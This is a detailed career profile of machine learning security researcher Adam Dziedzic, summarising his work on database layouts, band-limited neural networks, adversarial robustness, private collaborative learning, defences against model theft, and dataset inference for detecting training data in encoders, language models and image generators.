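# Adam Dziedzic: career and research in machine learning security

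## From databases to cheaper neural networks: Warsaw to Chicago, 2007–2020

Adam Dziedzic is a computer scientist who works on the security and privacy of machine learning. He holds a tenure-track post at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany and, according to CISPA, co-leads its SprintML research group.

Dziedzic began his studies at the Warsaw University of Technology in October 2007, spent the autumn of 2010 at the Technical University of Denmark, and received a bachelor's degree in 2011 and a master's in 2013. His master's thesis compared NoSQL databases, which store data in forms other than linked tables. From April to December 2012 he was a technical student in the IT department of CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva. He spent the summer of 2013 as an analyst at Barclays in London, returned to Warsaw for a year as a research assistant, and then worked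 in Anastasia Ailamaki's database group at EPFL in Lausanne from October 2014 to June 2015. He started his doctorate at the University of Chicago in July 2015 and interrupted it in 2017 for internships at Microsoft Research, from March to June, and at Google, until September. These dates come from his CV. *Our new Faculty* (Theobald 2024), a profile for CISPA, puts CERN and Barclays after EPFL, but the CV shows that both came before it.

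### The database years

Until 2019 Dziedzic published only on databases. In Chicago he joined BigDAWG, a project of the Intel Science and Technology Center for Big Data with partners at MIT, Northwestern and elsewhere. BigDAWG is a "polystore", software that lets users work with several different databases as if they were one. It was built because no single database handles text, images, graphs and video equally well. Dziedzic worked on moving data between the database engines, and his paper on the problem with Aaron Elmore and Michael Stonebraker appears in the abstracts of the IEEE HPEC conference. In *BigDAWG Polystore Release and Demonstration*, O'Brien, Gadepally and colleagues (2017) announced an open-source version and reported using the system with oceanographers on genetic data from the sea.

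At Microsoft he worked on how a database should lay out its data. A B+ tree keeps rows in sorted order, so it can find a few of them quickly. A columnstore keeps each column separately in compressed blocks, which suits queries that add up millions of values. Microsoft's SQL Server allows both on the same table, and Dziedzic, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Columnstore and B+ tree*, measured when mixing them improves performance. On a 10-gigabyte table, the B+ tree was ten to a hundred times faster than the columnstore for queries that needed very few rows. With the data on disk, the columnstore became faster only once a query needed about 10% of the rows. Sorting the data before building the columnstore lowered that threshold to 0.09%. For many realistic workloads, a mixture used less than a tenth of the computing resources that either layout needed alone.

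The team also extended SQL Server's tuning advisor to recommend mixtures. Microsoft included the extension in a preview release in January 2017, two months before Dziedzic's internship began, so he presumably contributed more to the measurements than to the released tool.

He published his first paper on neural networks in 2019 with his doctoral adviser, Sanjay Krishnan, and two database researchers in the department, Elmore and Michael Franklin. They approached neural networks as database researchers would, studying how much memory and time a job needs and whether the user can trade them smoothly against the quality of the answer.

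### Training, inference and filters

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program gives the network examples with known answers, measures how wrong each output is, and works backwards through the calculation to find how each parameter should change to reduce the error. The list of those changes is called the gradient. During inference, which comes after training, the parameters stay fixed and the network computes answers for new inputs.

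Networks for images rely on convolutional filters, which are small grids of parameters, three by three for instance. The program lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each number in it by the pixel beneath, records the sum of the nine products, and moves the filter along by one pixel. A filter with negative numbers on the left and positive ones on the right produces large sums wherever the picture changes from dark on the left to bright on the right, so it marks vertical edges. Training sets these numbers. A network may hold thousands of filters, and sliding them over every image takes up much of the computing time.

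### Band-limiting

The Fourier transform offers another way to compute the same sums. It rewrites a signal as a mixture of waves, from slow (low frequency) to fast (high frequency), with one number, a coefficient, for the strength and position of each wave. Sliding a filter across an image then becomes multiplication, coefficient by coefficient. In *Band-limited Training and Inference for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic, Paparrizos and colleagues (2019) built on earlier observations that most images and time series are strongest at low frequencies, and that networks tend to learn filters that respond to low frequencies too. If so, many of the multiplications involve numbers close to zero and can be left out.

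Their procedure for each convolutional layer runs as follows.

1. Transform the input and the filter into frequencies.
2. Discard every coefficient above a cutoff, in both.
3. Multiply what remains, coefficient by coefficient.
4. Pad the gap with zeros and transform the product back into an ordinary grid.

In symbols, with $F$ for the transform and a mask $M_c$ that equals 1 for frequencies up to the cutoff $c$ and 0 above it, the band-limited convolution of an input $x$ with a filter $y$ is

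$$x *_c y = F^{-1}\{(F_x \cdot M_c)\cdot(F_y \cdot M_c)\}.$$

Step 2 saves memory and step 3 saves time. When the network learns from its errors, the gradient passes through the same mask, so only the permitted frequencies receive corrections. The program also keeps the transformed input and filter from the forward calculation, so it does not need to transform them again in the backward one.

Discarding a signal's highest frequency can remove noise, but it can also remove information a network needs. The signal 6.5, 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 is the sum of a constant 4, a slow wave (2, 0, −2, 0) and a fast wave (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). Removing the fast wave leaves 6, 4, 2, 4, which is an improvement if that wave was noise. The signal 5, 3, 5, 3 is a constant 4 plus a fast wave (1, −1, 1, −1). The same cutoff leaves 4, 4, 4, 4, so a network could no longer tell stripes from a flat grey surface.

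Real data fall between the two. When Dziedzic and his co-authors kept 90% of the signal's energy (the sum of its squared values) on one set of time series, average GPU memory use fell from 118 to 25 megabytes and accuracy fell from 64.40% to 63.52%. Keeping only 10% saved just 8 more megabytes and reduced accuracy to 40%.

### What it saved

The main result is in Dziedzic's doctoral thesis, *Input and Model Compression for Adaptive and Robust Neural Networks* (2020). He trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Discarding half of the coefficients lowered accuracy from 93.69% to 92.32%, but reduced GPU memory use by 40% and computing time by 30%.

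The 40% is measured against the same frequency-based network with nothing discarded, and frequency-based convolution uses a lot of memory to begin with, because the program has to pad each small filter with zeros to the size of the image. Dziedzic also compared band-limiting with 16-bit arithmetic, the more common way to save memory, which stores every number less precisely. In that comparison, the uncompressed baseline was apparently the ordinary convolution in PyTorch, a common software library, and the gain at 50% looks much smaller.

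| Set-up (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Test accuracy | Peak memory, share of GPU | Average GPU activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, nothing discarded | 93.69% | 16.36% | 24.38% |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 91.53% | 11.69% | 22.53% |
| 32-bit, 50% discarded | 92.32% | 14.98% | 21.70% |
| 32-bit, 85% discarded | 85.4% | 10.75% | 16.87% |

Peak memory dropped by about 8% at the 50% setting, while 16-bit arithmetic saved more memory but lost 0.8 points of accuracy. Band-limiting, however, allowed any setting in between, reduced accuracy gradually rather than suddenly, and could be combined with 16-bit arithmetic. Its results varied across networks. DenseNet-121, a deeper network, lost about four points of accuracy on the harder CIFAR-100 dataset at the 50% setting (75.30% to 71.18%), and at low compression, the time spent cutting and re-padding the grids cancelled the gain in speed.

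When Dziedzic ran a single convolution on one image and discarded the smallest possible amount, about 6%, the result was off by 22%. Yet networks built from such inaccurate steps classified images almost as well as before. His explanation is that the network adapts during training and comes to rely on the low frequencies. Two other experiments fit this explanation. Networks did best when inference used the same cutoff as training. When he varied the cutoff to keep a fixed share of the energy in each layer, ResNet-18 reached only 83.37% accuracy at nearly the same overall compression. He attributed the loss to constant changes in which coefficients the network could use.

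### From noise to attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. In one of the thesis's illustrations, the network classifies an altered photograph of a bull mastiff as a tiger cat. Such alterations tend to be in the high frequencies, which band-limiting removes, and compressing the altered photograph led the network to classify it correctly again.

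Besides saving resources, band-limiting defended against random noise, and accuracy held up better the more the network discarded. Dziedzic and colleagues also found that the band-limited network was more accurate than the full one in about 99% of cases when an attack changed individual pixels without access to the network's gradients. Band-limiting did not help against attacks that use gradients. These attacks use the same calculation as training, but they keep the parameters fixed and change the image in whatever direction increases the error. They still work because a band-limited network yields accurate gradients, which are all the attacker needs.

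In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) then asked whether related defences did any better. They treated band-limiting as one of a family of perturbation-based defences, which disturb the input enough to counteract the attacker's changes but not enough to make the network misclassify ordinary images. They compared frequency compression, reduced colour depth, a matrix method that keeps only an image's dominant patterns (SVD), and three kinds of random noise. Undefended networks fell to 0% accuracy under attack. If the attacker did not know about the defence, each method could restore accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. The strength of the disturbance mattered a good deal, but the choice of method made hardly any difference.

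That similarity helps attackers, because they need not know which defence is in use. Dziedzic and Krishnan designed attacks against Laplace noise, one of the three random methods, and tried the resulting images on all six defences. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 3% for frequency compression, 23 to 25% for colour depth, SVD and Gaussian noise, 39% for uniform noise and 47% for Laplace noise itself. Frequency compression, the defence most similar to Dziedzic's own method, was the weakest of the six, and attacks built for any of the others broke it. In a separate test with a fully adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, accuracy with frequency compression fell from as much as 50% to 0%.

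The defences seemed to work because the usual attacks look for the smallest change that fools the network. This leaves the altered image in an unstable spot, where another small disturbance can restore the right answer. Dziedzic and Krishnan measured this instability in the network's first and second derivatives around such images. An attacker who accepts a somewhat larger change, still invisible to people, gets past the defences.

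RobustNet, an earlier design by other researchers, held up best. It adds random noise before every convolutional layer, during training as well as in use. Attackers can cancel the randomness by averaging the gradient over repeated runs. Ten runs lowered RobustNet's accuracy by about 10%, and more runs lowered it little further. Dziedzic and Krishnan concluded that the noise was partly hiding the gradients from the attacker, which is weaker protection than removing the errors an attacker exploits.

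### Wi-Fi signals and unfamiliar text

The thesis has a practical application in radio. Mobile carriers wanted to run part of their LTE traffic on unlicensed frequencies (LTE-U) already crowded with Wi-Fi. To share fairly, an LTE-U base station has to know how many Wi-Fi access points are active nearby and adjust its own transmission time. Existing methods set thresholds on the energy of the received signal or searched for a repeating pattern in it. Dziedzic and his co-authors trained networks on recorded energy levels to count the transmitting access points, up to four in the recordings. They reported accuracy close to 99% in all cases, higher than either older method. The recordings were noisy and compressed well. As in the easy case of the four-number example, the high frequencies held little useful information, and discarding them could even raise accuracy.

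Compression had worse results in a paper on language, on which Dziedzic was fourth of six authors. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested how models trained on one kind of text, such as film reviews by experts, perform on another, such as reviews by amateurs. It used seven datasets to compare older language models with pretrained transformers such as BERT, which first learn from large amounts of general text. On judging whether two sentences mean the same, an older model, an LSTM, lost over 35% of its performance on unfamiliar text, while the transformer RoBERTa improved slightly.

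The transformers were also better at flagging text that did not belong to the task. When set to catch 95% of newsgroup posts mixed in with film reviews, older models wrongly flagged nearly all the reviews too. Larger versions of BERT were no more robust than smaller ones. Compressing image networks by band-limiting had made them steadier under random noise, but DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, could be less robust than the original. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that tests on familiar data alone would miss this loss.

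Other researchers extended band-limiting while Dziedzic was still writing his dissertation. One group used it to speed up reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and another replaced the fixed cutoff with a mask that the network learns. Dziedzic finished his doctorate in August 2020 and the next month moved to Toronto, where he worked on machine learning across institutions that cannot share their data and on model theft.

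## Learning without pooling data and defending models against theft: Toronto, 2020–2023

From September 2020 to September 2023, Dziedzic was a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in the same city. He worked in the CleverHans Lab, the group of his adviser, Nicolas Papernot. His regular co-authors included Muhammad Ahmad Kaleem and Haonan Duan in Toronto, Somesh Jha at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Xiao Wang at Northwestern University, and Franziska Boenisch, who now leads the SprintML group with him.

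### Why federated learning leaks

A hospital that trains a diagnostic model could usually build a better one with other hospitals' records, but privacy law may forbid pooling them. A common workaround is federated learning, in which each hospital trains on its own records and sends only the gradient to a central server. The server combines the gradients into one shared model.

The records stay where they are, but the gradients carry information about them. A single unit in a network computes $z = w \cdot x + b$ from an input $x$. If $L$ is the error, the two gradients are

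$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}.$$

Anyone who receives both can divide the first by the second and recover $x$ exactly. In practice a hospital sends a sum over many records, which mixes them together. But the server chooses the parameters it sends out, and if a unit responds to only one record in the batch, that unit's sum contains only that record's contribution, so the record can still be recovered. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, concluded that federated learning alone does not keep data private from a dishonest server.

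### Voting on an encrypted case

Dziedzic had already worked on an alternative. *CaPC Learning* (Choquette-Choo, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) described a protocol in which hospitals exchange diagnoses instead of gradients. CaPC stands for "confidential and private collaborative". One hospital asks the others for a second opinion as follows.

1. The asking hospital encrypts the case and sends it to the others. The encryption is homomorphic, which means that a computer can do arithmetic on the encrypted numbers without decrypting them.
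2. Each answering hospital runs its own model on the encrypted case and obtains a score for each diagnosis, still encrypted, so it cannot read them.
3. The asking hospital and each answering hospital turn the scores into a vote for the top diagnosis, and split that vote into two random-looking numbers. A vote of 1 might become 58 and −57. Each side holds one number, so neither knows the vote.
4. The answering hospitals send their numbers to a separate party, the "privacy guardian", which adds them up and adds random noise. The asking hospital adds up its own numbers.
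5. The guardian and the asking hospital jointly compute which diagnosis has the highest total. Only the asking hospital learns the result, and it learns nothing else.

The hospital that asked can then add the case and its new label to its training data. Because the hospitals exchange only labels, each can keep its own network design.

The noisy vote comes from PATE, an earlier method that Papernot helped to develop. In PATE, a single owner splits its data, trains a "teacher" model on each part and releases only the winner of a noisy vote among the teachers. Both PATE and CaPC return one label per question. *Private Multi-Winner Voting for Machine Learning* (Dziedzic, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2022) extended them to votes with several winners.

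### What the noise protects

The encryption hides the case and the models, but the answer itself can still give something away. In a close vote, one patient's record might tip one hospital's model and so decide the winner. Somebody who knew the other votes could then infer that the record was there. Differential privacy sets a limit on such inferences. A noisy procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $d$ and $d'$ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes $S$,

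$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta.$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means the outcome is almost equally likely with or without the record, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions.

Suppose ten hospitals answer, and their models vote 7 to 3 for pneumonia. Without one patient's record, the vote would have been 6 to 4. If the guardian adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each total, the losing answer ends up with the higher total with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{erfc}(m/2\sigma)$, where $m$ is the original margin and erfc is the complementary error function, which gives the tail of a bell curve.

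| Noise | Wrong answer at 7–3 | Wrong answer at 6–4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 2 | 8% | 24% |
| σ = 7 | 34% | 42% |

At σ = 7 the two columns are close, so the answer reveals little about whether the patient's record was used. But the asking hospital gets the minority opinion a third of the time, too often for the answer to be much use in diagnosing pneumonia. Adding more voters solves this problem. If fifty hospitals split in the same proportion, 35 to 15, the same noise flips the result only 2% of the time, and one patient can still change only one vote.

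This is why CaPC needs a fairly large group. Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested it with 50 participants on CIFAR-10, using σ = 7, and with 250 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, using σ = 40. Each answer uses up some privacy, so the participants set a limit on total ε and stop when they reach it. After about 550 questions each, the asking parties' models had improved by 4.09 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.92 on SVHN. The gains were larger when some classes were scarce in the participants' data, with accuracy averaged over the classes rising by up to 9.94 points on CIFAR-10.

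The privacy budgets behind these gains were very different. On SVHN, ε was 2, which allows an outcome to be about seven times more likely with a record than without it. On CIFAR-10, ε was 20, which raises that factor to $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. The real leakage may be far smaller, but a bound that loose guarantees very little. The experiment with 50 parties therefore shows that the collaboration was useful, but does not establish strong privacy. In a separate comparison on SVHN, increasing the number of participants from 150 to 400 lowered ε from 3.50 to 1.91 and raised the gain in accuracy from 0.62 to 3.87 points.

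Running a model on encrypted data also took 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as running it normally. The guarantees depend on everyone following the protocol, even if they snoop on what they receive, and on the guardian not colluding with anybody. For small groups, Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggested that each hospital split its data and act as several voters. Dziedzic kept working on the problem, and his CV lists a 2023 paper on serverless collaboration that is secure against participants who break the rules and a 2024 paper on data from several hospitals.

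### Making thieves do more work

The other main subject of the Toronto years was model theft. When a company sells access to a model, customers send inputs and receive answers. A customer can save these pairs and train their own model on them. The customer never sees the original's parameters, but with enough answers the copy behaves much like the original, and the customer avoids most of the cost of collecting and labelling data.

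Earlier defences distorted the answers, which also hurt honest customers, or tried to identify suspicious queries. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) left the answers intact but made users spend computing time to get them. Before releasing an answer, the server sets a puzzle of the kind used in Bitcoin mining. It sends a string of characters, and the user's computer has to find an ending for it such that a hash function, which scrambles text into a fixed-length number, gives a result starting with $k$ binary zeros. The computer can only find the ending by trial and error, which takes about $2^k$ attempts on average, while the server can check it with a single calculation.

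To decide which users get hard puzzles, the team reused PATE to measure how much each answer reveals about the training data. The owner trains 50 or 250 teacher models on separate parts of that data and has them vote on each query. The more the teachers disagree, the more the answer reveals. The server adds up the information revealed to each user and compares the total with what an ordinary user would have received after the same number of queries. The computing time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the difference.

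The results on CIFAR-10, where the original model was 95.6% accurate, show where this works.

| Who is asking | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s | 65.7% |
| Thief with photographs of other things | 30,000 | 494 s | 86,185 s | 87.8% |
| Thief with synthetic images | 20 million | 322,000 s | 2.95 million s | 87.2% |
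| Thief with images like the training data | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s | 91.7% |

The defence makes a thief with the wrong kind of photographs wait a day instead of eight minutes. But the thief in the last row waits only about 24% longer, the same increase an honest customer sees, and gets the best copy in under three minutes. That attack also uses unlabelled images of the right kind, and Dziedzic and colleagues pointed out that a thief may not be able to collect them. However, someone copying a model for a particular job is quite likely to have images from that job, so the defence mainly stops thieves who lack suitable images.

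They also tried adaptive attacks. In one, the attacker picked the queries on which the model seemed most certain, which lowered the measured cost but usually made the copy worse. In another, the attacker knew the exact cost of each query but gained little, because ordinary images all had about the same cost. An attacker could also spread queries over many accounts. The team proposed calculating the cost of each query separately to prevent that, but left the idea for later work.

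### Why encoders are harder to protect

By 2022 companies such as OpenAI and Cohere had begun selling access to encoders, which turn an image or text into a list of numbers that customers use in their own programs. Self-supervised learning produces these models from unlabelled data. A common design returns 2,048 numbers for an image, while a classifier might return a single label, so each answer gives someone trying to copy the model much more to learn from.

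In *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) compared copying a model from the lists of numbers it returns with copying from labels. They trained copies to return the same numbers as the original, then tested each by adding a simple classifier on top. With 9,000 queries to an encoder trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, they made a copy that scored 76.9%, against 79.0% for the original. When they compared the two methods, copying from the lists of numbers gave 75.5% and copying from labels gave 66.9%.

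Results were less consistent for copies of a larger encoder, which had been trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. After 200,000 queries, a copy scored 90.5% on pictures of clothing, compared with the original's 91.9%. On the harder CIFAR-100, a copy made with 250,000 queries scored 57.0%, compared with 71.45%. A thief could nearly match the original on simple tasks using far fewer images than it was trained on, but could not replicate it perfectly.

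The team then reviewed the existing defences and found that most depended on things an encoder does not have. The puzzles used PATE to set their difficulty, and PATE needs teachers that vote for labels. Detecting suspicious queries requires some idea of a normal one, but customers may use an encoder for almost anything. Adding noise to the output lowered performance by up to 10% for a thief and 1 to 2% for honest customers, but the thief in that test made no attempt to adapt. More refined distortion would require the owner to know what each customer was building.

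A watermark worked better. They trained an encoder so that its output showed whether an image had been rotated by more or less than 180 degrees, and copies of the encoder kept this property clearly enough for a statistical test to detect it. But the owner has to add the watermark during training, and it fails if the thief guesses what it is.

In *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023) defended encoders against theft by tracking how much of the encoder's output space each user's answers had covered. A customer with one task, such as sorting photographs of shoes, should stay in a small region, while a thief who wants to copy the whole encoder has to explore widely. As coverage grows, the system lowers the quality of the answers. It also transforms the answers differently for each account, so one customer's answers still fit together but a thief cannot simply combine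 answers from several accounts.

Dubiński and colleagues reported that this made stealing inefficient and kept the encoder useful for legitimate customers. But the defence depends on customers querying the encoder with a narrower range of images than thieves do. It would miss a thief who needs the encoder for only one task, and mistake a customer with very varied images for a thief.

### Proving ownership after a theft

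If prevention fails, an owner may still want to prove that a rival's model is a copy. Pratyush Maini, Mohammad Yaghini and Papernot had introduced dataset inference for this purpose in 2021. Models behave slightly differently on data they were trained on, and copies inherit the difference. The difference on one image is too small to prove anything, but it adds up over many images. Membership inference, by contrast, tries to decide whether each individual example was in the training data. The original dataset inference method measured how far images lie from a classifier's decision boundary, the line between one label and another, but encoders have no such boundary.

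In *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (2022), Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues replaced it with a test of how typical each output looks. A trusted arbitrator runs the test using the owner's private training images, the suspect encoder and a held-out set of comparable images that the owner did not train on.

1. Split the training images into two parts and run the first through the suspect encoder.
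2. Fit a statistical model, a mixture of bell curves, to the resulting lists of numbers.
3. Run the second part and the held-out images through the encoder, and compute how likely each output is under that model.
4. Test whether the training images score higher on average than the held-out ones.

If the p-value, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance, is below 0.05, the arbitrator concludes that the encoder is stolen. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.

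In the main experiments, every stolen encoder fell below the threshold and every encoder that was not stolen stayed above it. The margin was sometimes small, as the highest value for a stolen encoder was 0.040 and the lowest for the others was 0.075. Shuffling the output numbers or padding them with zeros did not hide a theft. Copies made with few queries often went undetected, but they were also of lower quality.

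The team suggested supporting the test with two measures of similarity between encoders, but each has a weakness. Shuffling the numbers in an encoder's output reduces cosine similarity almost to zero. The score based on mutual information differed little between innocent encoders (0.90) and a stolen one (0.94).

A month later, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, reported serious problems with the original version for classifiers. They split CIFAR-10's training images at random into two halves of 25,000, then trained the "victim" on one half and an innocent model on the other. The test flagged the innocent model as stolen, with a p-value around $10^{-8}$. Using more of the victim's images as evidence strengthened the false result. Maini and colleagues had trained their innocent model on the same public images they used to set up the test, which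 probably made the test look more reliable than it was.

Thieves could also evade the test. Szyller and colleagues trained a model on adversarial examples made from the victim's data, which changed how the model behaved near its decision boundaries and made the test inconclusive. This training lowered accuracy from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100.

Evasion also works for encoders, and by a simpler method. In an appendix, Dziedzic and colleagues continued training a stolen encoder on 50,000 other images. The p-value was still about $10^{-12}$ after 5 passes through those images, but it was 0.68 after 25. They had criticised watermarks partly because a thief can remove them by this kind of further training. They did not report how good the encoder still was after 25 passes, so it is hard to say how much quality a thief would lose by evading detection this way.

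It is less clear whether the false accusations also occur with encoders. The researchers tested only innocent encoders trained on a different dataset from the victim's, such as CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10. They did not test the case that had caused the false accusations, in which the victim and an innocent model are trained on separate halves of the same dataset.

The encoder test may do better, because an innocent encoder was trained on neither the owner's images nor the held-out ones and should treat them alike if both come from the same source. Under the protocol, the arbitrator mixes all the images and splits them at random, as the team did for SVHN, whose published training and test sets differ. Szyller and colleagues had used CIFAR-10's published test set for comparison, and a slight mismatch between it and the training set may have contributed to their false alarms. But a random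 split does not protect an innocent company that collected some of the same images as the owner, which could easily happen if both gathered photographs from the web.

Xie, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models*, listed an innocent encoder trained on similar but separate data among the cases a test has to handle. Dziedzic and his colleagues had used 200,000 of ImageNet's 1.2 million images, so Xie and colleagues overstated the problem when they objected that his method has to process the whole training set, which takes too long for ImageNet. Their own test, however, needed only 0.1% of the images. It checks whether an encoder gives unusually similar outputs for different crops of the same image, a sign that it saw the image in training, and compares the result with an encoder they trained without the disputed data. Like Dziedzic's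 test, it requires the owner to have a private set of images that the suspect has never seen.

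## Proving what a model was trained on and what it produced: CISPA, since 2023

After joining CISPA in 2023, Dziedzic adapted the statistical test he had used on stolen encoders to disputes over training data. A novelist or photographer may suspect that a company trained a model on their work, but the company does not disclose its data. *A new method can detect whether copyright-protected images were used* (Koltermann 2025), a CISPA press release, reports that photographers and illustrators are among those increasingly asking whether this has happened. Sometimes a model reproduces a training image almost exactly, which makes the case easy to prove. Usually, though, the evidence has to come from small differences in how the model responds to the work.

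### Why one example says so little

Membership inference on a single text or picture is the obvious way to test whether a model was trained on it. A language model tends to assign higher probabilities to each next word in text from its training data, but it also does this for any predictable sentence. A large model often trains on each text only once, among trillions of words, so one text has very little effect on the model.

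Several published tests seemed to work anyway. Maini, one of the inventors of dataset inference, explained why in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), written with Hengrui Jia, Papernot and Dziedzic. They examined a leading test that uses only the least probable words in a passage. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random other one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The test scored about 0.7 on Wikipedia articles from before and after 2023, but about 0.5 when both groups of articles came from the same period. When the team replaced the older training articles with equally old ones that the model had never trained on, the score went back up to 0.7, which showed that the test had been detecting the age of an article.

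Identifying single images from a model's training data is no easier. In *CDI*, Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2024) tried four existing tests on eight image generators, setting the thresholds so that the tests wrongly flagged 1% of images not used in training. At that setting, the best test caught an average of 2.2% of the training images, compared with the 1% that random guessing would catch.

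### Adding up weak signals

Dataset inference pools many such signals. For a writer who suspects a language model, the procedure is as follows.

1. The writer gives a neutral arbiter a suspect set, such as passages from published books, and a held-out set of comparable passages that the company cannot have seen.
2. The arbiter splits both sets in half, runs the first halves through the model and computes many membership scores for each passage.
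3. A simple regression finds the weights that best separate the two sets, and so combines the scores into one.
4. The arbiter applies those weights to the second halves and runs a t-test, which checks whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain.

An illustration with invented numbers shows why this can work. Suppose training on an image shifts its combined score by 0.1 standard deviations. Given one training image and one other, the scores point the right way only 53% of the time. With $n$ images in each set, the difference between the averages, measured in standard errors, is

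$$z = 0.1\sqrt{n/2}.$$

With 100 images in each set, $z$ is 0.7, which is too small to count as evidence. With 2,000, $z$ is about 3.2, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large only about 0.08% of the time (one-sided).

If the model never trained on any of these images, but the two sets' scores differ by 0.1 only because the held-out images are more recent, $z$ is again 3.2 and $p$ is again 0.0008. Collecting more images makes this false result look stronger, with $z$ rising to 7.1 at 10,000 images in each set. The method therefore depends on the held-out set.

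### Results on text and images

Maini and colleagues tested the procedure on Pythia, a family of open language models trained on a public collection called the Pile. Each of the Pile's 20 subsets has a portion withheld from training, which makes an ideal held-out set. The researchers combined 52 scores and used 1,000 texts each from the training and withheld portions. The p-value was below 0.1 for all 20 subsets, and often below $10^{-30}$. It never fell below 0.1 when they compared two withheld portions.

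A threshold of 0.1 sounds lax for an accusation, but it is stricter than it looks. The team repeated each test on ten random splits and combined the results as

$$p = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{10}(1-p_i).$$

Ten results of 0.05 combine to 0.40. To get below 0.1, the ten runs have to average about 0.01.

More than half of the subsets needed only about 100 texts. Detection worked better on larger models and on models whose training data still contained duplicates. Maini and colleagues attributed both effects to memorization, since a model that memorizes more of its training examples also behaves more differently on them than on other texts. In *Finding NeMo* (2024), Dziedzic and Boenisch looked for the neurons responsible for memorization in diffusion models.

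These models generate most of today's AI images, and CDI, short for "copyrighted data identification", is the version of dataset inference for them. Jan Dubiński of the Warsaw University of Technology and Antoni Kowalczuk of CISPA led the work. A diffusion model trains on images with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. Its prediction error is

$$L = \lVert \epsilon - f_\theta(z_t, t)\rVert^2,$$

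where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ the noisy image at step $t$ and $f_\theta$ the model. The error tends to be slightly smaller for training images. Dubiński and colleagues measured it at ten noise levels and added two new signals. One of them overwrites the 20% of the image's internal representation that affects the error most, and measures how well the model restores it. The other searches for a small change to the noisy image that lowers the error, which goes further on training images.

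The new signals made a large difference for some generators, in one case cutting the number of suspect images needed for $p < 0.01$ from 20,000 to 2,000. The test needed only 70 images for a model trained on 80,000 captioned photographs, but 6,000 for one trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. For some models, it still worked when the company had used less than half of the suspect images. For image sets that weren't used in training, the average p-value was about 0.4.

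The method tests a collection as a whole, so it cannot prove whether "specific images" were used, although the press release says it can. The owner also has to supply a held-out set, which in the experiments was as large as the suspect set, and few illustrators have 6,000 unpublished pictures. Dubiński and colleagues suggested using sketches of released works, but sketches differ from finished pictures in ways unrelated to training, and differences of that kind produce false proofs.

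As with the encoder test, a high p-value is inconclusive, because the collection may have been too small. Full access to the model's parameters reduces the number of images needed. Without it, the arbiter still needs the model's noise predictions at chosen steps, which ordinary customers do not get. For this reason, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for Diffusion Models*, objected that existing tests depend on a model's internal network, and proposed one that uses only a service's image-variation function.

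### Doing without a real held-out set

Critics focused on the held-out set. Szyller and colleagues had already shown that the original test for classifiers could give false positives. In 2024, a group led by Zhang argued that suitable held-out data is rarely available for language models, and *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) added that the source of the data may no longer exist, so nobody can collect more. Maini and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. They gave the example of a book's author, who often keeps rejected drafts of a chapter that could serve as the held-out set.

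Dziedzic's own group then showed that this answer is fragile. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them, and trained a model on 450. They ran dataset inference on posts the model had not seen, with other unseen posts as the held-out set. This should be about as fair a comparison as a real author could offer. The test still gave a false positive, indicating that the model had trained on the posts, with $p = 0.002$ when they took 5 passages from each post and $p < 0.001$ when they took 10 or more. Each post has its own topic and vocabulary, and more passages per post made the two sets easier to tell apart. A t-test assumes that passages are independent, but 25 passages from one post are not, which probably explains much of the failure. An author could also cheat by choosing a mismatched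 held-out set.

They addressed this by generating the held-out set. They fine-tuned a language model on some of the author's short passages, cut the remaining ones in two, and had the model write a new ending for each. The real endings became the suspect set and the synthetic endings the held-out set. Asking GPT-4 for paraphrases had failed, partly because it used words like "remarkable" and "moreover" too often. A classifier could separate those paraphrases from the originals with a score of 99%, compared with 52% for the new endings.

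Even that small difference produced false accusations, so they added a correction. One classifier uses the text alone to predict whether an ending is real or synthetic, while a second also uses the suspect model's membership scores. The test counts the scores as evidence of training only if they help the second classifier perform better than the first.

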